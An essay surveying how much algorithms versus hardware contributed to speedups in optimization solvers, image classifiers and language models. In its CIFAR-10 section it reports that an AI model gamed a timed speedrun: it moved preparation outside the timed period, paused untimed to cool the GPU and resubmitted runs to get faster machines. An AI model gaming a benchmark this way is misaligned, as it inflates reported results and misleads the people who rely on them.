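The simplex method searches only the corners of the region of allowed plans, because if there is a best plan, at least one corner is optimal. In the example, it could start at the corner where the workshop makes nothing, move along an edge to four tables ($2,000), and then to three tables and one and a half cabinets ($2,100). The only other neighbouring corner, three cabinets, earns $1,200, so the method stops. Interior-point methods, which solver developers also call barrier methods, move through the middle of the region instead. They usually need far fewer steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations.

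Solvers use branch and bound for integer programs. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and gets one and a half cabinets. It then splits the problem into two branches, one with at most one cabinet and one with at least two. The best plan in the second branch is two tables and two cabinets, which earns $1,800. The first branch allows up to about $2,067, but with three and a third tables, so the solver splits it again and finds the plan with four tables, which earns $2,000. It can then drop any branch whose upper limit is $2,000 or less. Each subproblem is a node in a search tree, and a hard problem can produce millions of nodes.

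Cutting planes shrink the tree by adding limits that every whole-number plan satisfies anyway. Halving the limit on boards gives 3t + 2c ≤ 12. Adding the limit on days gives 4t + 4c ≤ 18, so the workshop can make at most four and a half pieces of furniture. Whole pieces can number at most four:

t + c ≤ 4

The new limit rules out the plan with half a cabinet. The linear program's best plan is now four tables and no cabinets, so the solver never has to branch.

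Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins. If the workshop also had room to store only ten pieces, presolve could delete that limit, because 24 boards are enough for at most six pieces. Solvers also use heuristics that look for good plans early, which lets them drop more branches.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from around 2001 on a Pentium III PC with solvers from around 2020 on a modern one. These are four of the integer problems they timed:

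| Problem | Nodes, old solver | Nodes, new solver | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 57 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 209 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 13,700 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 43,725 |

The largest speedups came where the new solvers needed far fewer nodes. Of 339 integer problems, the old solvers finished two without branching and the new ones finished 25. Koch and colleagues could not say how much each technique had contributed, partly because the companies do not publish everything their solvers do. The techniques also reinforce one another, so when one presolve step removes some variables, another can often remove more.

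### The 43-million-fold speedup

According to Martin Grötschel, a German mathematician who works on optimization, a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear programming algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. A 2010 report by the US president's science advisers made the claim widely known, and Grace included it in her survey.

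The arithmetic is right, since 82 years is about 43 million minutes and 1,000 × 43,000 is also 43 million. On a log scale, algorithms account for 61% of the gain. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about once a year, compared with once every eighteen months for hardware.

The 82-year figure must have been calculated, since nobody ran a program for that long. If the split between hardware and algorithms is correct, the 1988 program would have needed about 30 days on a 2003 computer, which is short enough to test. Multiplying by 1,000 for the slower hardware gives 82 years. The factor of 1,000 may also be an assumption, since it is almost exactly what Moore's law gives for fifteen years at a doubling every eighteen months.

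The bigger weakness is that Grötschel's result comes from one problem. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, studied a range of linear programs over nearly the same period, from 1987 to 2001. Koch and colleagues report that he credited machines and algorithms equally, with a gain of about a thousandfold each. The algorithmic gain on Grötschel's model was 43 times as large as Bixby's figure for algorithms. One extra year cannot explain much of the difference, because CPLEX became only 2.3 times as fast on an average linear program between 1997 and 2001.

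The choice of problem matters at least as much in integer programming. Koch and colleagues list speedups for nine integer problems, ranging from 33 to 43,725. If hardware contributed a factor of 20 to each, then on a log scale algorithms account for 14% of the smallest speedup and 72% of the largest. Someone could find a problem to support almost any view of algorithms, and people tend to repeat the most striking cases.

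### Tests of CPLEX on fixed hardware

Bixby's tests of successive CPLEX versions avoid this weakness by using 1,852 mixed-integer problems and the same hardware throughout. Hernandez and Brown combined results for CPLEX with later ones for Gurobi and found that solving speed had doubled every 13 months over 21 years. That is more than 19 doublings, or a speedup of several hundred thousand times. Grace also reported that some integer programming algorithms had roughly doubled in speed each year.

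Other summaries of the CPLEX record show slower progress. Koch and colleagues collected these average speedups, to which the last column adds the doubling time each one implies:

| Type of problem | Versions compared | Problems | Average speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1997 to 2001 | 677 | 2.3 | 3.3 years |
| Integer | 1991 to 2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 2.6 years |
| Integer | 1997 to 2002 | 758 | about 12 | 1.4 years |
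| Integer | 2002 to 2012 | 2,928 | 4.71 | 4.5 years |

The second row is hard to reconcile with a doubling every 13 months, which would have produced a speedup of about 28,000 between 1991 and 2007, not 68. Andrea Lodi, who published the figure of 67.9, also reported that within 30,000 seconds the 1991 version solved 15.0% of the 1,852 problems, or about 280, and the 2007 version solved 67.1%. The average over 1,734 problems must therefore include many that the 1991 version did not solve in that time.

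If each unfinished run counts as 30,000 seconds, a problem that neither version finished shows no speedup, even if the new version came much closer to finishing. At least 490 of the 1,734 problems would fall into that group. Leaving them out would raise the average speedup to about 360, still far below 28,000.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how testers combine the results. The 13-month figure depends on multiplying the speedups from one version to the next. If every step used the same problems, time limit and type of average, the product would equal the speedup from the first version to the last, because the times for the versions in between would cancel out. The product can be much larger if each step uses different problems. For example, a tester may leave out problems that both versions solve almost instantly and ones that neither can solve, so that each step measures progress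 on problems that were challenging but solvable at the time. The 13-month figure describes how fast solvers improved on those problems, and it does not mean that any single problem became several hundred thousand times as fast to solve.

Speedups were also larger for harder problems in the other comparisons. Between 1997 and 2002, the average speedup was 528 times for problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours, compared with 12 times for the whole set. Between 2002 and 2012, the speedup was as much as 78.6 times on problems that were challenging for the older version. The 2002 to 2012 figure is too low, because the older version reached the 10,000-second limit on 732 problems and the newer one on 87.

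### Twenty years of solvers compared directly

Koch and colleagues measured the speedups from hardware and algorithms separately. For hardware, they ran a 2000 version of CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7 processor. On 33 linear programs, using an interior-point method, the newer machine was 21 times as fast on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. In a second test, using a specialised form of the simplex method, it was 20 times as fast on average. When other work kept the rest of the new processor busy, its advantage fell by half.

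For algorithms, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine. For each problem, they took the fastest solver of each period. The old group contained CPLEX, Xpress and, for linear programs only, MOSEK. The new group added Gurobi for both types of problem and COPT for linear programs. On problems that both groups could solve within 24 hours, the average results were:

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Total | Algorithms' share, log scale |
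|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 | 42% |
| Integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 57% |

The algorithms' share for integer programs, for example, is log 50 / log 1,000. A factor of 50 over twenty years means that algorithms became 22% faster each year, doubling in speed every three and a half years. For linear programs, the doubling time was a little over six years. Hardware doubled in speed every 4.6 years, much more slowly than in Grötschel's account. If hardware contributed a factor of 10 instead of 20, as on the busy processor, the algorithms' share rises to 49% for linear programs and 63% for integer programs.

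Some features of the test favour the new solvers. They could use all eight cores of the modern processor, while most of the old ones could use only one, so part of the factor of 50 depends on newer hardware. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on MIPLIB, the public collection that supplied the integer problems. The new solvers would not run on the old computer, so the shares measure what better algorithms add on a modern one. If better algorithms would have added less on a Pentium III, their Shapley share would be lower.

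A larger bias works in the opposite direction, because the factor of 50 covers only the 105 of 339 integer problems that the old solvers finished within a day on the modern machine. For the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, 149 of 240 problems could be solved only by the new solvers, which took 104 seconds on average. The old solvers would have needed more than a day for each, so the average speedup on these problems was more than 830. With a factor of 20 from hardware, the algorithms' share would be at least 69%.

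Koch and colleagues warn against combining the two groups of problems into one number, because the result depends on how long the tester is willing to wait. They calculated the "speedup" on the 2017 problems in six ways, using the same solvers each time:

| How each unfinished run counts | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| As 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
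| As 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

With the hardware speedup fixed at 20, the algorithms' share ranges from 55% to 75% across this table. A short time limit hides progress, and a heavy penalty for unfinished runs can exaggerate it, because nobody knows how long those runs would have taken. The speedup of 50 on problems solved by both groups and the count of 149 newly solvable problems are more informative when reported separately.

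Faster machines did little to make the remaining problems solvable. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so running the solvers 12 times as long, or on a machine 12 times as fast, solved few more. Problems tended to be either fairly easy for the old solvers or out of reach. Koch and colleagues found that the first solution of an integer problem almost always came from better algorithms. Later speedups came from both algorithms and hardware, and mostly from hardware once a problem had become easy.

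Linear programs rarely showed this pattern. The old solvers could finish almost all of them given enough time and memory, and the limit was usually the size of the problem. No solver could solve zib03, a test problem with 29 million variables and nearly 20 million constraints, when researchers published it in 2008. CPLEX first solved it in April 2009, after 139 days. Koch and colleagues later solved it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times as fast, on a machine with 88 cores. This gain came from better software combined with many more cores and enough memory to hold the problem, so neither the original factor of nine nor the one of 20 describes it well.

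Newer hardware may also help integer solvers less than it used to. Most of the recent algorithmic improvements reduce the number of nodes a solver must examine in its search tree, whereas extra cores mainly let it examine more nodes at once. If a solver finishes a problem at the first node, it has no tree to divide between cores.

### Solvers built for graphics processors

In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs are best at doing the same arithmetic on large, full tables of numbers, while the tables in linear programs are mostly zeros. The simplex and interior-point methods also require long sequences of steps, each depending on earlier ones.

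First-order methods suit GPUs better. In the workshop example, such a method would start with a rough plan and a price for each board and each day of work. It would raise the price of boards if the plan uses too many and lower it if some are left over. It would then shift the plan towards products that earn more than their boards and days cost. Repeating these two adjustments brings the plan closer to the best one. Each round needs little more than multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, which a GPU can divide among thousands of cores. However, the method may need many thousands of rounds, and its answer is approximate.

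In 2021, Google researchers introduced PDLP, a solver of this kind that runs on ordinary processors. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang adapted it for GPUs in 2023, and commercial solvers have since added similar methods. On some very large linear programs, these solvers are much faster than the older methods.

It makes little sense to divide such a gain between algorithms and hardware. A simplex program from 2001 would gain little from a GPU, and a first-order method would have been slow on a 2001 PC. In Christiano's terms, the newer software is better adapted to bigger computers. In the extreme case where neither change helps alone, the Shapley formula gives each exactly half of the gain, but that doesn't show that the two were equally important. Comparing running times also ignores the price of the machines, and a data-centre GPU costs far more than an ordinary processor.

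### A theoretical advance found by AI

Koch and colleagues wrote that linear programming had seen little theoretical progress in the twenty years they studied. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes how an OpenAI model solved two of the field's main open problems in November 2026.

The more general result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains what was missing. Since Leonid Khachiyan analysed the ellipsoid method in 1979, mathematicians had known that linear programs could be solved in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in

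n, d and L

where n is the number of constraints, d the number of variables and L the number of bits needed to write down the data. Under that guarantee, recording the workshop's costs to more decimal places could increase the number of arithmetic operations, even though the numbers of products and limits stayed the same. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound that depends only on n and d. Whether one exists was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of important open problems in mathematics. The new algorithm uses no random choices, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, and a computer has checked the key parts of the proof.

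No one seems to have published timings of the new algorithm against existing solvers, so its practical speed is unknown. Its guarantee is a poor guide to speed, because it limits only how fast the work grows in the worst case and may hide a very large constant. The ellipsoid method also had a better guarantee than the simplex method but was too slow to replace it. In a March 2026 talk, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts described simplex as much faster than theory could explain. The new algorithm adds nothing to the speedups that Bixby or Koch and colleagues measured until someone implements it and it beats current solvers on real problems.

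The second result is about how many edges the simplex method may have to follow. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that any two corners are joined by a path of at most n − d edges, where n is the number of sides and d is the number of dimensions. The workshop's region has four sides in two dimensions, so the limit is two, which is the number of moves in the example above. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) points out that the conjecture would help explain why simplex rarely needs many moves in practice. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010 with a shape that needs about 5% more edges than Hirsch's limit. The OpenAI model proved that no polynomial bound holds either, so a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot always finish in polynomial time.

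This does not make existing solvers slower. Huiberts notes that the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that real simplex programs do not follow the theoretical method exactly. Many slightly change the limits of a problem before solving it. She and her colleagues had already proved that such a simplex method runs in polynomial time.

### Algorithms written for a single problem

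AI has also produced practical gains. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave OpenAI's model ten MIPLIB problems that appeared to still be open after nine years of work on solvers. A single AI agent worked on each problem and was told to design an algorithm specifically for it. Rybin found that the agent outperformed all human-designed software within 30 to 60 minutes. For three of the ten, it proved a solution optimal in 11 to 34 minutes, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026). Conventional software had found one of these solutions in 2019, after running for 11 hours.

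These results are hard to compare with those of Koch and colleagues. CPLEX and Gurobi are general programs that users can apply to new problems unchanged, whereas the agent designed a new method each time. The 30-minute figure also excludes the computation used to train the model and doesn't measure how much the model used while working. The agent could also search the internet, and in a few cases across Rybin's wider set of tests, the best solution was already in the literature.

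The problem of tuning arises again when AI is used to write a general solver. The developer of popso, an AI-written integer solver, advertised that it solved more problems than the established open-source solvers HiGHS and SCIP. Huiberts argues in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* that popso's benchmark results are invalid because the developer tuned it on the test problems. Testing it on new problems from the same generators would not fix this, since a solver tuned to one sample is also tuned to others of the same type. Parts of popso's code also came from HiGHS and SCIP, so even a valid lead over them would have measured an improvement on existing algorithms, not the performance of a solver written from scratch.

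## How much of the progress in image classification came from algorithms?

Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy by a factor of 44, while Moore's law made computation about 11 times cheaper. A later statistical study estimated even faster algorithmic progress. It attributed 25 to 71% of the gain in accuracy to algorithms, depending on which two classifiers it compared. Both estimates count the compute used in training, when a classifier learns from examples, whereas the tests of linear and integer programming solvers timed finished programs.

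### ImageNet and training compute

Most of the evidence comes from the ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, each with one correct label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of new photographs for which the program's first guess is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the program's five best guesses, a looser standard that helps when a photograph shows several objects.

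The leading programs since 2012 have been neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network guesses the label of a photograph, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It usually goes through the whole training set many times. Adjusting the parameters takes about twice as many operations as making the guess, so:

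training compute = 3 × operations per guess × number of images × number of passes

### What Grace saw in 2013

Grace's survey appeared a year after neural networks took the lead, and most of its evidence on vision came from older methods. Her main source was the PASCAL contests, which began in 2004 and sometimes tested new programs on earlier years' images. Programs had to judge whether a picture contained an object such as a car, or locate it. Grace described progress in 2011 at locating objects as slow, and results for some kinds of object got worse. She also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2012 that the best programs for most vision and language tasks tended to level off well below human ability, with further gains slow and difficult.

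In a separate email, Davis cited the then-recent success of Geoffrey Hinton's group as an example of a startling improvement. Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with the network now called AlexNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that AlexNet beat the competing programs by about 11 percentage points, and that the error rate in the challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

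Yann LeCun, who developed this type of network in the 1980s, credited the win to very efficient GPU code rather than a new algorithm. The code let the team train a network in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying out improvements. In an email that Grace quotes, LeCun called the method "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the team's own paper, also mentions the GPU code, along with the network's 60 million parameters.

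LeCun's explanation is hard to classify as either algorithmic or hardware progress. GPUs were hardware progress, but the older programs in the contest could not use them in this way. In Christiano's terms, AlexNet was software better adapted to bigger computers. Grace did not try to calculate how much each cause contributed, and she could not have done so from her sources.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

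Percentage accuracy is a poor measure of steady progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The first improvement cuts the number of errors by a factor of 500, while the second cuts it by less than half. Hernandez and Brown therefore measured how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

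They retrained AlexNet and most of the later networks from public code, using mostly the suggested settings. Their AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, slightly below the published result, and this became the reference level. For each later network, they counted the passes through the training set until it did at least as well. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per guess and trained for 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, used 0.39 billion and needed only four passes. The saving is therefore:

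(0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) ≈ 44

Algorithmic efficiency doubled about five and a half times in seven years, and Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time as 16 months. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over that period. On a log scale, algorithms account for 61% of the combined savings from algorithms and hardware.

These networks each set a record for efficiency:

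| Network | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much computation per image as AlexNet but needed far fewer passes over the training data. The ShuffleNets reduced training computation mostly by using less per image.

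Hernandez and Brown did not measure how much each technique contributed, but they name five likely causes:

- **Sparsity.** The designer leaves out many of the connections between parts of the network.
- **Batch normalization.** The network rescales the numbers passing between its layers, which makes training faster and more stable. Its inventors reported a 14-fold saving in one comparison.
- **Residual connections.** Each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it.
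- **Architecture search.** A program tries out many network designs. EfficientNet, which relied on this, needed 1.8 times less compute than the best ShuffleNet.
- **Appropriate size.** A network built for high accuracy is wastefully large for a lower target. Shrinking one such network, ResNet-50, halved the compute it needed to match AlexNet.

More accurate networks did not always need less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, though it eventually became more accurate.

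The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the later networks' parameter adjustments shrank during training, but left AlexNet on its original schedule. This often improved a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

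Other choices probably make the figure too low. Developers had tuned the later networks for high final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and the public version of AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original. The figure also excludes the progress AlexNet made by reaching a level that no program had reached before. On the other hand, the count covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute used to search for EfficientNet's design.

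The dollar cost of training a network can fall much faster than the number of operations required. Hernandez and Brown cite the DAWNBench contest, in which the price of training to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year of the contest's announcement. Their own measurement at that accuracy found only a tenfold fall in operations over about four years. The price also reflects better chips, cheaper rental and code that uses the chips more fully.

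### A statistical model of 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining old networks. They collected the accuracy, training data and estimated training compute of 124 models tested on ImageNet, taking at most three from each paper. They excluded networks designed by architecture search, the kind that set the last record in the table above, because these probably respond differently to extra compute.

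Their formula for top-1 accuracy, P, leaving out random error, is:

P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a log scale:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

The formula expresses compute as a multiple of AlexNet's compute, and data as a multiple of the 1.28 million training images. For AlexNet, both multiples are 1, so both logarithms are zero. The formula then gives σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%.

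Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. With the training set held at its original size, it predicts these accuracies:

| | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times AlexNet's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 61% | 75% |
| Methods of 2020 | 78% | 84% |

Either change adds more accuracy when it is made first, because accuracy is closer to its limit when the second change is made. The Shapley method averages each change's contribution over the two orders, which attributes 57% of the gain in this example to algorithms.

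### The nine-month doubling time

The coefficients in the formula for C show how much compute a year of better algorithms is worth. A year adds 0.159 to C. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. The doubling time is therefore:

0.107 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, or about eight months

Erdil and Besiroglu report a slightly longer doubling time, 8.95 months, because they refitted the model to many random resamples of their data and took the average. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 months. A doubling time of 4 months would mean that algorithms make compute eight times as effective every year, while 25 months would be slightly slower than Moore's law.

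Forecasters have used the central estimate anyway. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. It also estimates, very roughly, that further algorithmic progress could have let developers train ViT-H/14, a leading network with 89% accuracy, with about ten billion times less compute.

Better algorithms mainly helped networks make use of compute. In every comparison, at least three quarters of the estimated contribution of algorithms came through effective compute. The yearly gain of 0.019 in the formula for D is too small to distinguish from zero, so the study found no clear evidence that later methods learned more from the same number of images.

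### Shares for particular pairs of networks

Erdil and Besiroglu then used the fitted model to calculate Shapley shares for several pairs of well-known networks:

| Earlier network | Later network | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
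| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The models in the first two pairs were trained on the same number of images, so data contributed nothing. BiT-L and ViT-H/14 were trained with far more images and compute, which left a smaller share for algorithms. The model used to estimate these shares has a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the smaller share reflects faster growth in data and compute and is not evidence that research on algorithms slowed down.

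Epoch AI's summary of its researchers' results, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, rounds them to 45% algorithms, 45% compute and 10% data. These figures fairly describe the progress from AlexNet to the large networks of around 2020, but in the later steps alone, algorithms account for 25 to 35%.

The paper concludes that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally, but its figure for compute includes larger budgets as well as better hardware. ViT-H/14 used roughly 8,500 times as much training compute as AlexNet. Eight years of Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give only a 16-fold increase, which is less than a third of that growth on a log scale. Most of the compute share therefore came from using more machines or running them for longer, so hardware progress alone contributed much less than algorithms.

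The shares also do not show how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, because compute and algorithms improved together throughout the period the regression covers. In the LessWrong discussion *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one reader argued that a ban on larger training runs would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI, since researchers find new algorithms through many small runs. Another replied that comparisons across time can help with forecasting but are not causal models of research.

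### Why the target accuracy can change the rate tenfold

Erdil and Besiroglu used their model to estimate what a study like Hernandez and Brown's would find at different target accuracies:

| Target top-1 accuracy | Time for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The rate varies elevenfold across the table, but nearly all of the change comes in the last step. This is because σ(D) in the formula is 0.86 for 2012 methods and the original training set, so accuracy cannot exceed 86% however much compute the network gets. Just below that ceiling, each further point of accuracy takes an enormous amount of compute, and a later method that raises the ceiling slightly saves almost all of it. For targets above the ceiling, the old method never succeeds, so the predicted saving is infinite. These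 predictions come from a fitted formula, which may fail far from the data.

Hernandez and Brown were worried about this problem, so they checked a second target, the accuracy of ResNet-50. They found a doubling time of 17 months, almost the same as at AlexNet's level. This agrees with the upper rows of the table, where the target makes little difference, but the check compares only two networks and its arithmetic is uncertain. OpenAI's public list of efficiency records gives the two networks' training compute as 17 and 0.75 units, which is a 23-fold saving, but labels the saving as tenfold. If the saving was 23-fold, the doubling time would be shorter, at about a year.

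The choice of target does not explain why Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu found one of nine months. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that it is part of the reason, because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their own model predicts a halving time of 7.7 months near that level, about half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. They also suggest that retrained old networks benefit from newer software libraries. Those libraries mainly make chips perform the same operations faster, so they should have little effect on either result, because both studies count operations.

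Uncertainty in the estimates could explain the whole gap, since the interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that trend lines through a handful of record-setting models are noisy, and some have implied savings of 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models use more data but can have the selection bias that Whitfill described.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

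The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested a much longer period in 2022 by rebuilding a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the result as evidence that algorithms matter, because modern techniques cut the error rate by more than half. The original images no longer existed, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. He then trained the network with old and new methods on small and large sets of images. These are the numbers of mistakes on 2,007 test digits:

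| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

The modern methods included a better measure of error during training, a better rule for adjusting the parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to keep it from relying too heavily on any of them. Karpathy also shifted the images by a pixel at random to vary the training data. On the small set, these changes removed 61% of the mistakes, while seven times as much data removed 34%.

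Most of this gain required both new methods and more training compute. Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as needing no additional compute, but that is true only of using the finished network. The modern version went through the training images 80 times instead of 23, so training took almost four times as long. At the original 23 passes, the changes Karpathy tried cut the mistakes only from 82 to 72. More passes did not help the old version much either.

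Faster hardware made the extra training practical. The original network took three days to train on a 1989 workstation, while the rebuilt one took about 90 seconds on a laptop, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times. But the rebuilt network trained more slowly on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, than on the laptop, because it was too small and processed too few images at once to use the GPU's full capacity.

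Some new algorithms also worked poorly at the old scale. Karpathy built a vision transformer, the type of network that includes ViT-H/14, with about as many parameters and operations as LeCun's 1989 network, but it could not match the older design. He also noted that residual connections and normalization, two of the techniques that Hernandez and Brown credited for their 44-fold saving, become useful mainly in much larger networks. Part of the measured progress in vision therefore depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues later found for text.

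### Newer records on small images

The two ImageNet estimates end in 2019 and 2022. More recent measurements come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. In a contest similar to the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single A100. Jordan (2024) set a record of 3.29 seconds, described in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, and later cut the time to 2.59 seconds.

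Jordan's code collection, *cifar10 airbench*, also gives operation counts for a harder target, 96% accuracy. Standard training of ResNet-18, a common choice in research, takes seven minutes and 32.3 quadrillion operations. Jordan's program takes 27.3 seconds and 3.1 quadrillion operations. Of this 15-fold speedup, a factor of about ten comes from using fewer operations, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from performing them faster. These figures compare common practice with the best known method, so they are weak evidence of how fast the field improved from year to year.

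Since then, most of the gains at 94% have been small. The company Hiverge reduced the record to 1.98 seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how the research group Fulcrum asked three AI models to beat that time in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed, while Claude Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds. That is 1.8 times faster than Jordan's 3.29 seconds, achieved in a little over two years, or one doubling about every two and a half years. The pace is slower than in either ImageNet study, but programmers had already optimised the 2024 program heavily, and a two-second run leaves little time to cut.

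Fable's main improvement was to train on images of 24 by 24 pixels first, then 28 by 28, and use the full size only towards the end. The network learns less from smaller images, so it needs slightly more training steps, but the early steps are so much faster that the total time falls. Programmers had already used this technique in ImageNet speed contests, but not in the public CIFAR-10 records. As in the NanoGPT speedrun, the gain came from adding a known technique to a program that didn't use it.

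Fable's timed improvement over Hiverge's program was initially 22%, but it fell to 7.6% after an audit removed changes that did not make training more efficient. Fable had moved some of the preparation outside the timed period and paused for 60 untimed seconds to let the GPU cool. In some runs, it had also resubmitted the same program to try to get a faster machine.

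## Do the findings hold for language models?

In the domains Grace surveyed, algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. For language models, estimates of algorithmic progress range from slightly slower than current hardware progress to about four times as fast. The low estimates cover small training runs or include only changes to the model and its training method. The high estimates cover larger runs or also include better training data and cheaper use of finished models.

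### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then refine it in post-training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Most studies of algorithmic progress cover only pretraining, which has a simple measure of success called the loss, or log-perplexity.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

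Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published one that became known by the name of their model Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.58. Making both numbers ten times larger takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 2.13. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower it by less.

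### An estimate of threefold progress a year

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the first large-scale estimate, using the approach Erdil and Besiroglu had developed for images. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test sets. They added time to the scaling law by assuming that each year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying N and D each by a constant factor. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the product of the two factors is the yearly gain in effective compute.

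In the paper's preferred analysis, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The conference version of the paper gives a wider interval of about 2 to 22 months, so the common summary of "threefold a year" is much less certain than it sounds.

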